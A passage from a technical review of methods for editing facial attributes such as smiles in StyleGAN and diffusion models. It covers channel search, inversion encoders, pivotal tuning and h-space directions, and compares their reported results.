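The scores are easier to interpret as counts. A number that is equally important to m of the 31 attributes, and unimportant to the rest, has a disentanglement score of 1 − log₃₁ m, so the scores correspond to about 11 attributes per number in Z, 5 in W and between 2 and 3 in S. Likewise, the completeness scores correspond to about 140 numbers per attribute in Z, 15 in W and 3 in S. The completeness formula gives slightly higher scores to longer codes, since an attribute spread over ten numbers would score 0.63 in W and 0.75 in S. This difference is too small to explain the gap between the actual scores of 0.57 in W and 0.87 in S.

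Comparing S with W+ required a separate test, using faces that were each built from 18 unrelated w codes. These faces looked less natural, and only 25 attributes were common enough to use. S again scored higher than W+ on disentanglement (0.63 against 0.54) and completeness (0.81 against 0.64).

All these scores measure how well numbers predict attributes, not what happens when someone changes a number. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) extracted features from language models' activations. Most of the features predicted only one of four properties of a sentence, such as its tense or sentiment, but changing one feature often affected several of these properties. The case for S therefore depends mainly on edited pictures.

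### Finding a channel from a few examples

The search for a channel starts from examples that have the attribute, and it needs no examples without it. For each channel, Wu and colleagues take its value in every example, subtract the channel's average over all generated faces, and divide by its standard deviation over those faces. They then compute the mean of these standardised deviations and divide its size by their spread:

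θ = |mean deviation| / standard deviation of the deviations

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across all faces, and its values in four smiling faces are 2.8, 3.2, 2.8 and 3.2. The standardised deviations are 1.6, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.4, with a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 0.4, so θ = 5. Another channel has standardised deviations of 5, 1, 5 and 1 in the same faces. Their mean is larger, at 3, but their spread is 2, so θ = 1.5. The first channel ranks higher because it deviates by a similar amount in every smiling face.

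The list of mean deviations is a mean-difference vector in standardised units, so it has the problem White found in CelebA. If most of the examples are women, channels that control apparent sex will deviate too. But in S these unwanted differences may be in other channels, which the user can leave unchanged instead of balancing the groups.

Wu and colleagues first tried the method with 1,000 examples of each attribute. They dropped 14 of the 40 CelebA attributes because they were too rare, too subjective or (like "mouth slightly open") intermediate between two extremes. For each of the remaining 26, they ranked the 6,048 feature-map channels by θ and examined the effects of the top 30. For 16 attributes, at least one of these channels controlled the attribute on its own, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did.

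The search found none for the other ten, including "young" and "high cheekbones". Youth seems to combine several features, because Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair. They think the search failed for high cheekbones because that feature is correlated with smiling. For two of the ten, arched and bushy eyebrows, the search missed channels that another method found.

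One method, from Wu and colleagues, looks for channels that act on one part of the face. It calculates where a small change to a channel would most affect the picture, and compares this area with an automatic outline of the hair, mouth and other regions. Across a sample of 1,000 faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 channels acted consistently on the same region. Wu and colleagues judged that seven of the ten most localised mouth channels had a meaningful effect. None of the other 3,040 channels, which control colour, was localised.

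Combining the two methods greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Wu and colleagues drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 examples for sideburns, smiling and grey hair, and counted a search as successful if the five top-ranked channels included one they had already verified. With 20 examples, more than 92% of searches succeeded when limited to channels that act on the relevant part of the face. InterFaceGAN used 20,000 faces, although a classifier rather than a person labelled them. A user still has to try up to five channels and judge the pictures.

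Using more than ten examples makes it less likely that an irrelevant channel will rank high by chance. If the 6,048 channels were independent and Gaussian, the largest θ among irrelevant ones would typically be about 2 with ten examples and about 1 with twenty. Limiting the search to the mouth also reduces this risk because fewer channels are compared.

### Attribute Dependency

To measure side effects, Wu and colleagues introduced Attribute Dependency. They edit a face until a classifier's score for the target attribute has changed by a fixed amount, then measure how far the scores for the other attributes have moved. Each change Δlᵢ is divided by σᵢ, the standard deviation of that score over many generated faces. With k other attributes, the mean version is the average over all edited faces of

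(1/k) Σᵢ |Δlᵢ| / σᵢ

The paper's formula omits the absolute value signs, but without them a rise in one score would cancel a fall in another. If an edit changes three other scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 standard deviations, its mean Attribute Dependency is 0.3. The maximum version uses only the largest change, here 0.6. This is a useful check because a big change in one attribute can almost disappear in an average over 30 attributes.

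Changing the target feature by the same amount with every method makes the comparison fair, because any method has few side effects if its steps are small enough. Wu and colleagues used the classifier's raw score, which keeps rising after the probability is close to 1. They ignored whether that score meant yes or no, because their lipstick classifier sometimes labelled men wearing lipstick as not wearing it. As a control, they measured how much the scores vary when the face stays the same, by keeping the code fixed and changing only the random noise that StyleGAN2 adds for details such as single hairs.

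They compared single channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on 3,000 faces for gender, grey hair and lipstick. For all three attributes and at every step size, the single channels had the lowest mean and maximum Attribute Dependency, and they also changed identity least, as measured by a face-recognition network. In the example pictures, InterFaceGAN added wrinkles along with grey hair, and GANSpace lightened the face when it added lipstick. The comparison did not include smiling, so it is only indirect evidence that a smile channel changes other features less than a smile normal does.

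Limiting side effects can also weaken the edit. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) counted how often they could raise each target score by one standard deviation before the face stopped looking realistic. Their own method moves several channels that act on the same region and adjusts the feature maps to fill that region.

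| Edit | Method | Successful edits | Mean Attribute Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | InterFaceGAN (W) | 95% | 0.25 |
| Bangs | Single channel | 78% | 0.25 |
| Bangs | Several channels | 97% | 0.20 |
| Bushy eyebrows | InterFaceGAN (W) | 96% | 0.21 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Single channel | 84% | 0.11 |
| Bushy eyebrows | Several channels | 93% | 0.10 |
| Black hair | InterFaceGAN (W) | 93% | 0.23 |
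| Black hair | Single channel | 58% | 0.16 |
| Black hair | Several channels | 84% | 0.14 |

Changing a single channel had much smaller side effects than InterFaceGAN for eyebrows and hair colour, but it failed more often. It had no advantage for bangs, perhaps because bangs come in many shapes. Wu and colleagues had found eight channels that control them.

### A smile or only part of one

The appendix to *StyleSpace Analysis* lists one channel for smiling, number 501 in layer 6 (both counted from zero), which ranked first in the search. Layer 6 works on a 16-by-16 grid and receives its settings from the sixth copy of w. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that, in the original StyleGAN, adding the smile vector to the fifth and sixth copies gave a strong smile with relatively little change of identity.

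Wu and colleagues list the channel under "mouth", so it may produce a whole smile or only lift the corners of the lips. Psychologists who code facial expressions distinguish between the two. They divide an expression into action units, the smallest visible movements they can link to particular muscles. Pulling up the lip corners is one action unit, and raising the cheeks, which narrows the eyes, is another.

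The channel may well change more than the lips. Each cell in layer 6 covers 64 by 64 pixels of the finished picture, which is too coarse to draw a lip corner. The later layers fill in the details, and they learned from photographs in which raised lip corners usually come with lifted cheeks. The appendix also lists the size of the face or eyes as related to this channel. That probably means the size changes with the channel, since the corresponding entry for the hat channel is "nothing change".

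A smile classifier also responds to channels that Wu and colleagues didn't list. In *Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (2023), Yan, Zhao and Shen ranked channels by how much a small change in each would alter the classifier's score. Channel 501 again came first for smiling, but channels 113 and 378 of the same layer also ranked high. These two channels were the top two for "chubby". They probably make the cheeks fuller, which happens in a smile as well as in a heavier face.

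Moving several channels together gave a stronger smile in Yan and colleagues' tests, changing the smile score by 7.80 standard deviations, compared with 5.67 for a single channel. The side effects grew in about the same proportion, so the ratio of intended to unintended change was similar (8.9 and 8.4). They also report a ratio of only 2.5 for Wu and colleagues' method, which is puzzling because both methods rank channel 501 first. Perhaps the older method picked a different channel when they ran it on their much smaller set of examples.

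None of these experiments measured muscle movements or reported how much the smile channel opens the mouth. A program that rates action units, like the one Valenzuela and colleagues used, could measure both. If the channel moves only the lip corners, it would be poor at making natural smiles, but psychologists could use it to vary one movement at a time.

Some researchers still use StyleGAN to make such graded expressions. *Toward individual-level calibration in affect recognition with perceptual adjustment queries* (2026) blends the W+ codes of a neutral and an expressive photograph, changing only the layers for fine detail. Brightness still drifted noticeably between frames, even though the researchers had adjusted every frame to the same average brightness. Blending changes every channel in those layers, including any that affect the lighting, so changing a single channel might avoid the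 drift.

### Facial movements in macaques

In *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions*, Igaue, Correia-Caeiro and colleagues (2025) applied the channel search to monkeys. Most available photographs of macaques show neutral faces, so the team used a second program to copy movements from videos, many of them computer-generated, onto 353 photographs. They then trained StyleGAN2 on real and animated pictures covering 16 expressions and movements.

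They changed the search by subtracting the codes of neutral faces from those of expressive faces, which removes much of what is specific to the animal. They also looked for movements shared by several expressions. For mouth opening, they averaged θ over five expressions with an open mouth, such as screaming and yawning, and subtracted its average over seven others, such as blinking and looking left. The average of the top five channels largely separated open from closed mouths in 20 animals that the model had not been trained on. In example pictures, changing a single channel (number 81 in layer 2) opened and closed the mouth.

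That channel was also among the top five for yawning and for the bared-teeth display (a grin-like expression). Another channel was among the top five for six different expressions, including barking, chewing and screaming. In this model, an expression therefore looks more like a combination of shared movements than a single setting, as it does when expressions are coded with action units. Igaue and colleagues hope to find channels that match individual action units but have not yet tested this.

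The training pictures probably made the channels easier to find, because copying one movement onto many animals produces pairs of pictures that differ in little besides that movement, much like White's photographs and their blurred copies. Igaue and colleagues set the strength of each edit by hand and did not measure Attribute Dependency, so it is unclear how much else changes when an edit opens the monkey's mouth.

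## Editing a photograph of a real person

Most of the edits in the last three sections started from faces that the generator had made, so the researchers already had the codes. To edit a photograph, the user must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. The reproduction may look like somebody else, or it may be an excellent likeness that becomes distorted when the user adds the smile vector.

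### Two ways to find the code

In optimisation, the program starts from some code w, generates the picture G(w), measures how far it is from the photograph, and uses the derivatives of that distance to adjust w slightly. It repeats this with the adjusted code hundreds or thousands of times. The distance usually includes LPIPS, which compares how an image-recognition network responds to the two pictures, since pictures can look alike even when few of their pixels match. The program also has to penalise patterns in StyleGAN2's random noise, or it would store part of the photograph there instead of in the code.

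The alternative is to train an encoder once on many pictures. It can then compute the code of any new photograph in a single pass. For InterFaceGAN, Shen and colleagues reported that optimisation took about three minutes per picture and an encoder took under a tenth of a second. Tov, Alaluf and colleagues (2021) argue in *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* that encoders also produce codes that are easier to edit. An encoder's output varies smoothly with its input, so similar photographs get similar codes, whereas optimisation may stop at an arbitrary point.

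### Why the best likeness is the hardest to edit

Wu and colleagues inverted photographs into three of StyleGAN2's latent spaces. Reconstructions were best in S, followed by W+ and then W, but edits looked most natural in W, followed by W+ and then S.

W has too few numbers to reconstruct every face accurately, while W+ has 18 times as many. S has slightly fewer numbers than W+ but more freedom, because in W+ the colour settings have to share their w with settings for feature maps.

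The same freedom lets the search reach codes unlike any the generator received in training. During training, all 18 layers received the same w, or sometimes a mix of two, and each w came from the network that converts z. In a W+ code, the 18 vectors can differ widely from one another, or can be vectors that this network would never produce. W+ is also far larger than the set of natural pictures, so many pictures have more than one code.

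The same vector can change a picture by different amounts, depending on which code produced the picture. Suppose a generator has two layers that each receive one number, w₁ and w₂, and the width of the smile is the product w₁w₂. In training, the two numbers were always equal. The codes (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) produce the same picture, with a smile of width 4. Adding the smile vector (0.5, 0.5) widens the smile to 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 for the first code and 8.5 × 1 = 8.5 for the second. A vector chosen to suit codes like (2, 2) therefore overshoots on (8, 0.5).

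Tov and colleagues generated a picture of a car from a code in W, then inverted the picture into W+ and got a code that reproduced it closely. Edits that worked on the original code distorted the car when applied to the new one. Since the two starting pictures were almost identical, the difference in results must come from the codes.

### An encoder that stays close to W

The encoder that Tov and colleagues built, e4e (short for "encoder for editing"), outputs a single vector w and 17 offsets Δᵢ. The first layer of the generator receives w and each of the others receives w + Δᵢ. For the first 20,000 training steps all the offsets stay at zero. The training program then releases one more offset every 2,000 steps, starting with the coarse layers. For faces, training minimises

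L₂ + 0.8 × LPIPS + 0.1 × (1 − c) + 0.0002 × Σᵢ‖Δᵢ‖ + 0.1 × A

The first three terms favor reconstructions that resemble the photograph. L₂ is the difference between the pixels of the photograph and the reconstruction, and c is the cosine between a face-recognition network's outputs for the two images. The offset term keeps the 18 vectors similar to one another. The last term, A, keeps each vector inside W. Nobody has a formula for the shape of W, so a discriminator learns to tell real w vectors from the encoder's. A is small when the discriminator classifies the encoder's vectors as real.

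Tov and colleagues compared e4e with a version that lacks the offset term, the gradual release and the discriminator. For faces, that version is the same as pSp, an earlier encoder.

| Measure (faces) | pSp | e4e |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the 18 vectors around their average | 325 | 20 |
| Error in recovering the known code of a generated face | 365 | 58 |
| Pixel difference from the photograph (L₂) | 0.03 | 0.05 |
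| Perceptual difference from the photograph (LPIPS) | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Editing inconsistency when adding a smile | 48.1 | 19.9 |
| Share of choices as more realistic, before editing | 44% | 56% |
| Share of choices as more realistic, after editing | 14% | 86% |

So e4e preserves likeness somewhat less well but is much better for editing. To measure editing inconsistency, one encodes a photograph, adds the smile vector, generates the smiling face, encodes that face, subtracts the smile vector and measures the distance from the first code. A perfect encoder would score zero. If the encoder did not capture the new smile at all, it would return the original code, and the distance after subtraction would be the full length of the smile vector. The distance is in latent-space units, though, and pSp's codes are much more spread out, so part of the gap may be due to scale.

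The human choices are better evidence. Eighty-seven people looked at pairs of pictures and chose the more realistic one. They did not judge whether the edited face was still the same person, so the 86% does not measure how well identity was preserved. FID ranked the encoders the other way on the edited faces, with 62 for pSp and 81 for e4e (lower is better), while e4e did better on a similar statistical measure. Tov and colleagues trust neither measure. They point out that if an encoder gave every man a convincing beard, every picture would look real, but the statistics of the whole set would no longer match those of the photographs.

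The offset term keeps the 18 vectors similar, but an encoder trained with it and no discriminator produced codes that gave very poor edits, presumably because similar vectors can still all lie outside W. Tov and colleagues also blended the pSp and e4e codes of the same photograph in varying proportions. As the blend moved towards e4e, the face looked less like the person and its edited version looked more natural. A user can therefore choose the balance between likeness and natural-looking edits for each photograph.

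### Changing the generator instead of the code

All of this assumes that the generator is fixed. In *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images*, Roich, Mokady and colleagues (2021) adjust the generator itself, which they compare to shifting the dartboard after a near miss.

The program first runs 450 steps of optimisation in W, where edits work best. This gives a code w_p, the pivot, which the generator turns into a picture that resembles the photograph but may not be recognisable as the same person. The program then holds w_p fixed and adjusts the generator's weights for 350 steps, until w_p produces the photograph almost exactly. To edit the face, the user takes a smile vector s computed for the original generator and decodes w_p + αs with the tuned generator. The vector still works because the tuning changes the weights only slightly.

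Tuning can damage the generator's other faces. An optional penalty prevents most of this damage. It applies to codes 30 units from the pivot, in the direction of random faces, and discourages any change in the pictures those codes produce. The penalty matters most when a single generator is tuned on several people. When Roich and colleagues tuned one on 12 people without it, random faces developed visible flaws and changed identity.

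They tested four methods on 1,000 photographs from CelebA-HQ. A face-recognition network scored identity, with 1 as a perfect match:

| | Pivotal tuning | e4e | Optimisation in W | Optimisation in W+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity after reconstruction | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Identity after one edit (average of smile, pose and age) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Identity after all three edits | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
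| Head rotation from the same pose edit | 14.9° | 14.6° | 15.0° | 11.2° |
| Identity after a rotation of 10° | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Time per photograph | under 3 minutes | under 1 second | about 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |

Pivotal tuning has the best identity score in every row, and the same pose vector turns the head about as far as it does in W. Its lead over W+ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 when the rotation is fixed at 10 degrees, so W+ codes seem to preserve identity well partly because the edit changes the face less. Roich and colleagues did not repeat this check for smiles, where it would be just as useful. In their example pictures, the smile-removal vector failed to close the mouth when the code came from W+, and a face that barely changes will score well on identity.

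The identity scores for e4e are also odd, since they rise from 0.75 to 0.79 after editing, and an edit should not make a face more like the photograph. Perhaps the program compared the edited faces with the reconstruction rather than the photograph. If so, the scores after editing don't include the likeness lost during inversion.

Pivotal tuning uses the same smile vector for every face, but each person needs a slightly different generator. The method also needs a good pivot. When Roich and colleagues used a pivot from W+, the smile and pose edits became weaker, and when they started from a random or average code, the reconstruction was much worse.

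### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use both methods as tools. *NAMESAKES* (2026), which studies the people whose faces text-to-image models have memorised, uses e4e to blend several generated faces into one by averaging their codes. *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models* (2025) applies just 30 steps of pivotal tuning to a generator of three-dimensional faces.

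Newer encoders reproduce photographs better than both. Besides a W+ code, they output a grid of features that enters the generator at a middle layer and carries details such as a hat or the background. The grid also records the unsmiling mouth, so the network has to edit the grid along with the code. *MambaStyle* (Lopez, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to do this using pairs of generated faces, one from a code and the other from the same code plus an editing vector. The network receives the first face and the vector, and learns to produce the second.

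On CelebA-HQ photographs, Lopez and colleagues measured an LPIPS of 0.199 for e4e, 0.085 for pivotal tuning and 0.025 for their own encoder. Pivotal tuning took 124 seconds per picture, while their encoder took 0.023 seconds. StyleFeatureEditor, an encoder from 2024, reached 0.019 in 0.07 seconds. For reconstruction at least, it is therefore largely no longer necessary to choose between speed and fidelity. The comparison did not measure how well edited faces preserve identity.

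*Improving Generative Adversarial Network Generalization for Facial Expression Synthesis* (Akram, Khan and Mahmood, 2026) reports results that suggest newer encoders still face a trade-off between producing the intended expression and preserving identity. StyleRes produced the intended expression in 91% of pictures, with an identity score of 0.58. StyleFeatureEditor preserved identity better, at 0.64, but produced the expression in only 70%. The test set had only 44 pictures, half of them celebrity photographs, portraits and avatars from the internet, so the difference in success rate is about nine pictures. The paper was also promoting a rival method, which doesn't use StyleGAN's latent space and scored 93% and 0.64.

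A faithful inversion does not remove unrelated traits from the smile vector. In *AttDiff-GAN*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested StyleRes and an older encoder, HFGI, on CelebA-HQ. A classifier found a smile in 95% of the faces that StyleRes had edited to smile and in 84% of those edited with HFGI. But when the two methods removed smiles, some of the example faces changed apparent gender, much as White's had ten years earlier.

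Diffusion models need inversion too, and some now preserve identity better than StyleGAN does. *Zero-shot Face Editing via ID-Attribute Decoupled Inversion* (Hou, Wang and Zhao, 2025) compares methods on six kinds of edit, including changes of expression, to 200 photographs. StyleCLIP, which steers StyleGAN with a text description, scored 0.80 on identity and made the intended change 80% of the time. A diffusion autoencoder scored 0.85 and 82%, and the paper's own diffusion method scored 0.88 and 85%. Null-text inversion, a diffusion method designed for pictures of any kind, scored only 0.56 and 73%.

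## Smile directions inside diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise over many steps. In training, the program mixes each photograph x₀ with Gaussian noise n:

xₜ = √cₜ x₀ + √(1 − cₜ) n

Here t runs from 0 to T, often 1,000, and cₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, so x_T is nearly pure noise. A network learns to estimate n from xₜ. To make a new face, the program starts from random noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little of it at a time. The network runs on a different intermediate picture at every step, so there is no single obvious code that a user could add a smile to.

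One candidate for the latent space is the starting noise x_T. The DDIM sampling method adds no fresh noise, so the same x_T always gives the same face, and a program can run the steps backwards from a photograph to find its x_T. But x_T has as many numbers as the picture and mostly reflects its pixels. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) blended the x_T of two people and got pictures that kept the overall composition and background colours but looked like neither person.

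### A code for the face and a noise image for the rest

Preechakul and colleagues therefore gave the diffusion model an encoder that turns a photograph into a code z of 512 numbers. At every step, z scales the noise-removing network's feature maps channel by channel, much as the settings in StyleGAN do. The encoder and the network train together on the usual task of estimating noise, so the encoder learns to put into z whatever helps most with that task. After training, the program runs DDIM backwards from the photograph, with z as an extra input, to get a noise image x_T, which holds the detail that z leaves out.

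Drawing new noise images at random while keeping z fixed changed only small details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth. Changing z produced a completely different person.

They also measured how well the two-part code reproduces photographs. They trained on the Flickr faces used for StyleGAN and tested on 30,000 faces from CelebA-HQ, at 128 by 128 pixels. A lower LPIPS means a closer likeness:

| Code | Numbers per face | LPIPS |
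|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, W | 512 | 0.168 |
| StyleGAN2, W+ (14 layers) | 7,168 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary diffusion model, x_T only | 49,152 | 0.063 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, z with random x_T | 512 | 0.073 |
| Diffusion autoencoder, z and x_T | 49,664 | 0.011 |

z and StyleGAN's W code each contain 512 numbers, but z alone reproduces a face with less than half the error. Adding x_T makes the copy nearly exact, without the code search that StyleGAN requires.

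As in InterFaceGAN, the smile vector s is the weight vector of a linear classifier, here fitted to the z codes of labelled CelebA-HQ photographs. To edit a face, the program decodes z + αs together with the face's original x_T. In the example pictures, the mouth changed and almost everything else stayed the same, including the hair and background.

Linear classifiers also detected the 40 CelebA labels better from z than from StyleGAN's W codes, with an average AUROC of 0.925 against 0.891. AUROC is the probability that a random photograph with the label scores higher than a random one without it. Unlike the plain accuracy White used, it can't be raised by giving every photograph the same answer when a label is rare. It still measures how well a label can be detected, not how well it can be edited.

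An exact copy does not guarantee a good edit. Preechakul and colleagues warn that for photographs unlike the training faces, both parts of the code, z and the noise image x_T, may fall outside the range the model has learned. The reconstruction can still be excellent because x_T can hold so much detail, but changing z no longer has a predictable effect. StyleGAN's W+ codes have the same weakness. x_T also stays fixed during the edit, so any trace of the closed mouth in it could interfere with the smile.

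### Adding the smile inside the network

A diffusion autoencoder needs its own training run, but the method in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) edits pictures with existing diffusion models, without changing their weights. These models use a U-Net, a network whose first half shrinks the picture into smaller and smaller grids and whose second half enlarges them again. The method edits the activations h at the narrowest layer, and the space of these activations is called h-space. In one common face model, that layer is an 8-by-8 grid with 512 channels, so it holds 32,768 numbers, compared with 196,608 in the picture. Each step t has its own activations hₜ, and a full h-space code lists them for every step.

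Their method, Asyrp (for "asymmetric reverse process"), changes how the program takes each step. If ε is the network's estimate of the noise, an ordinary DDIM step is

xₜ₋₁ = √cₜ₋₁ Pₜ(ε) + Dₜ(ε)

Pₜ(ε) = (xₜ − √(1 − cₜ) ε) / √cₜ

Dₜ(ε) = √(1 − cₜ₋₁) ε

P is the clean picture that the network currently predicts. D, the direction term, puts back as much of the estimated noise as the next step should contain. Asyrp runs the network twice at each step, once normally to get ε and once with hₜ + Δhₜ in place of hₜ to get a changed estimate ε′. The changed estimate enters only the predicted picture:

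xₜ₋₁ = √cₜ₋₁ Pₜ(ε′) + Dₜ(ε)

To see why, write ε′ = ε + δ. Through P, the edit changes xₜ₋₁ by

−√(cₜ₋₁/cₜ) √(1 − cₜ) δ

If ε′ entered D as well, that would add

+√(1 − cₜ₋₁) δ

Neighbouring steps have nearly equal values of c, so the two changes mostly cancel. The program would take the extra noise out of the predicted picture and then put most of it back. For example, *CASL* (2026), which uses Asyrp as a baseline, generates faces in 50 steps, and one of these raises c from about 0.50 to 0.55. In that step, the change through P is −0.742δ and the change through D is +0.671δ, which leaves −0.071δ, about a tenth of the change through P alone.

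The cancellation is only partial, so a larger Δh can make up for it. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) applied Δh to both terms, increased its scale and got very similar edits. Asyrp's asymmetry therefore amplifies edits but isn't necessary for editing in h-space. Without it, the network runs once per step instead of twice.

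Kwon and colleagues find Δh by optimisation, adjusting it until the edited picture moves closer to a text such as "smiling face". They measure this with CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. *CASL*'s version uses a pair of prompts and 100 training pictures. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that the edit applies only in the early steps, which determine the overall content of the picture. According to *GeoNaviDiff* (2026), ordinary steps follow, and in the last stretch the program adds a little fresh noise at each step, which Kwon and colleagues use to improve picture quality.

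The method has been applied to faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. Haas and colleagues summarize their findings about h-space as three properties: the same Δh has the same effect on different pictures, a larger Δh has a stronger effect, and the sum of two changes produces both. The first two correspond to the claims that a smile vector works on every face and that its effect grows steadily with the step size. None of the three implies that the rest of the picture stays the same.

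### Smile arithmetic in h-space

Haas and colleagues repeated the old arithmetic in h-space. They subtracted the activations for an unsmiling face from those for a smiling one and added a fifth of the difference to a third face, which then smiled. To get a more dependable vector, they scored generated faces with a classifier for the CelebA labels and took the mean difference in activations between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A few labelled examples were enough for a stable smile direction, but they needed more than 200 to get a similar result from the noise images x_T.

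Haas and colleagues also tried photographs of 100 people, each posing with a neutral face and with several expressions at different intensities. White lacked this kind of paired collection for his smile vector. The team ran DDIM backwards on the photographs, recorded h along the way, and subtracted each person's neutral code from the code for the most intense expression. The resulting vectors gave generated faces the intended expressions, though the paper shows this only in example pictures.

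PCA found directions without using labels, as in GANSpace. The program computed components separately for each denoising step, then joined the first components of all steps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on. The resulting directions included ones for pose, sex, age and smiling. Only the smile direction's effect stayed in one region of the face. Random directions of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones ruined it.

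To find finer movements, Haas and colleagues looked for the changes in h that most alter the noise estimate for a particular face. These are the leading eigenvectors of JᵀJ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the noise estimate with respect to h. Wang and Ponce used the same expression for GANs. A user can also mark a region, such as the mouth, and count only changes inside it. The method found directions that open and close the mouth or raise the eyebrows, and a direction found on one face had a similar effect on others. Neither label-free method gave directions as easy to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms.

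The vectors from labelled examples had large side effects. To remove them, Haas and colleagues made each vector perpendicular to the others by projection, as Shen and colleagues had done with GANs. They then edited 100 random faces, repeated this ten times, and measured the results with CLIP. CLIP had played no part in choosing the examples, so the same classifier did not both define and grade the smile. The table gives the average change in each score for two of their five edits:

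| Edit | Smile | Glasses | Age | Gender | Hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, original vector | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Smile, after projection | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Glasses, original vector | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Glasses, after projection | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

The original smile vector changed the gender score more than the smile score. Projection reduced that side effect by about 70% and kept almost all of the smile. It worked less well for glasses, and adding a smile still changed the glasses score by 0.20. The corrected glasses vector changed the hat score by 0.36, up from 0.14 before the correction, even though it was perpendicular to the hat vector. Shen and colleagues had seen the same problem with age and glasses in StyleGAN.

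Some of these figures may make the problem look worse than it is. Four of the five original vectors changed the gender score by exactly 0.66, which suggests that they pushed most faces to the end of CLIP's scale. Weaker edits might have had smaller side effects.

Haas and colleagues add that h does not fully determine the image. When they swapped the h activations of two faces and kept the starting noise, x_T, the same, features such as apparent sex switched between the faces but the backgrounds stayed. The U-Net's skip connections cause this by carrying larger grids straight from the first half of the network to the second, bypassing the narrowest layer. This helps someone who wants to add a smile and keep the background. But h alone cannot represent a photograph as a GAN's latent code can, because the program also needs x_T.

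### Directions from weights and from prompts

All these methods need pictures, whether to label, to compare or to train on. Anand, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing*, instead read directions from the model's weights, as SeFa does for GANs. They use a self-attention layer in the first half of the U-Net. Such a layer lets each position in the picture draw on information from the others, and it begins by multiplying the features at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The editing directions are the eigenvectors of

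C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

This is SeFa's AᵀA, where A is the three matrices stacked together. The program adds an eigenvector to the features at every step between 0.8T and 0.5T, while the picture is still very noisy.

The paper argues that the leading eigenvectors most alter the output of the whole layer, but the argument relies on strong assumptions. One is that SᵀS is close to the identity, where S is the matrix of attention weights between positions. Because the entries of S are never negative and each row sums to 1, this holds only if each position attends almost entirely to one position and no two attend to the same one, which is rare in practice. The case for the method therefore depends on how well its edits work.

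Anand and colleagues tested 15 directions on 100 faces and compared the results with those of four other methods. Finding and applying an edit took 3 seconds with their method, 475 with Asyrp and 79 with the fastest of the others. Their edits also preserved identity better than Asyrp's (a similarity of 0.82 against 0.75) and matched the intended change better by a CLIP-based score (0.75 against 0.62). These figures are averages over all 15 directions, so they don't show how well the smile direction worked. The leading eigenvectors changed broad properties such as age and sex, and later ones changed smaller areas of the face. As with SeFa, a person has to look at the pictures to find out which direction is the smile.

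In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) avoid that search by giving a text-to-image model a prompt and recording h, so they know from the prompt what each vector represents. In an ordinary run h differs from step to step, so they use an add-on that trains the model to jump from noise to a finished picture almost at once, and keep the h from the first jump. One prompt takes about a second in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used model. To turn a king into a queen, they add the vector for "a portrait of a woman" and subtract the one for "a portrait of a man". The same difference also worked on a farmer and a scientist. Two prompts could produce a smile vector in the same way, but the paper's examples do not include one.

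Zeng and colleagues mainly study what a model associates with a concept. For each of ten professions, they compared the vector for a neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", with those for its female and male versions. They subtracted the cosine distance to the male version from the distance to the female one, so a positive value means that the neutral prompt lies closer to the male version. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the value was almost zero for teachers, and 58% of the teachers that the model drew were women. It was highest for pilots (0.047), of whom fewer than 2% were women. Between these extremes, the value matched the share of women only loosely. Doctors had a higher value than chefs (0.017 against 0.014), yet 45% of the doctors were women and only 12% of the chefs. The same comparison could show whether "a smiling person" lies closer to a smiling woman than to a smiling man, which is the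 imbalance White found in CelebA. But *SCALEX* works only with U-Nets, since it relies on their narrow middle layer, and Zeng and colleagues leave transformer-based diffusion models to future work.

### Lip corners without cheeks

Wu and colleagues did not establish whether their smile channel lifts only the lip corners or the cheeks too. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) built separate controls for 12 facial movements, called action units, in the z codes of a diffusion autoencoder. Lifting the lip corners and lifting the cheeks each had their own control. They used about 45,000 pictures of 32 people, in which experts had rated the strength of each movement.

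Because the two movements usually occur together, a linear model that predicts raised cheeks from z will treat lifted lip corners as evidence, and its weight vector will move both. Kirchner and colleagues reduce this by also giving the model the rating for the lip corners. In its simplest form the prediction becomes

cheek raising = z·w + k × (lip-corner pulling) + constant

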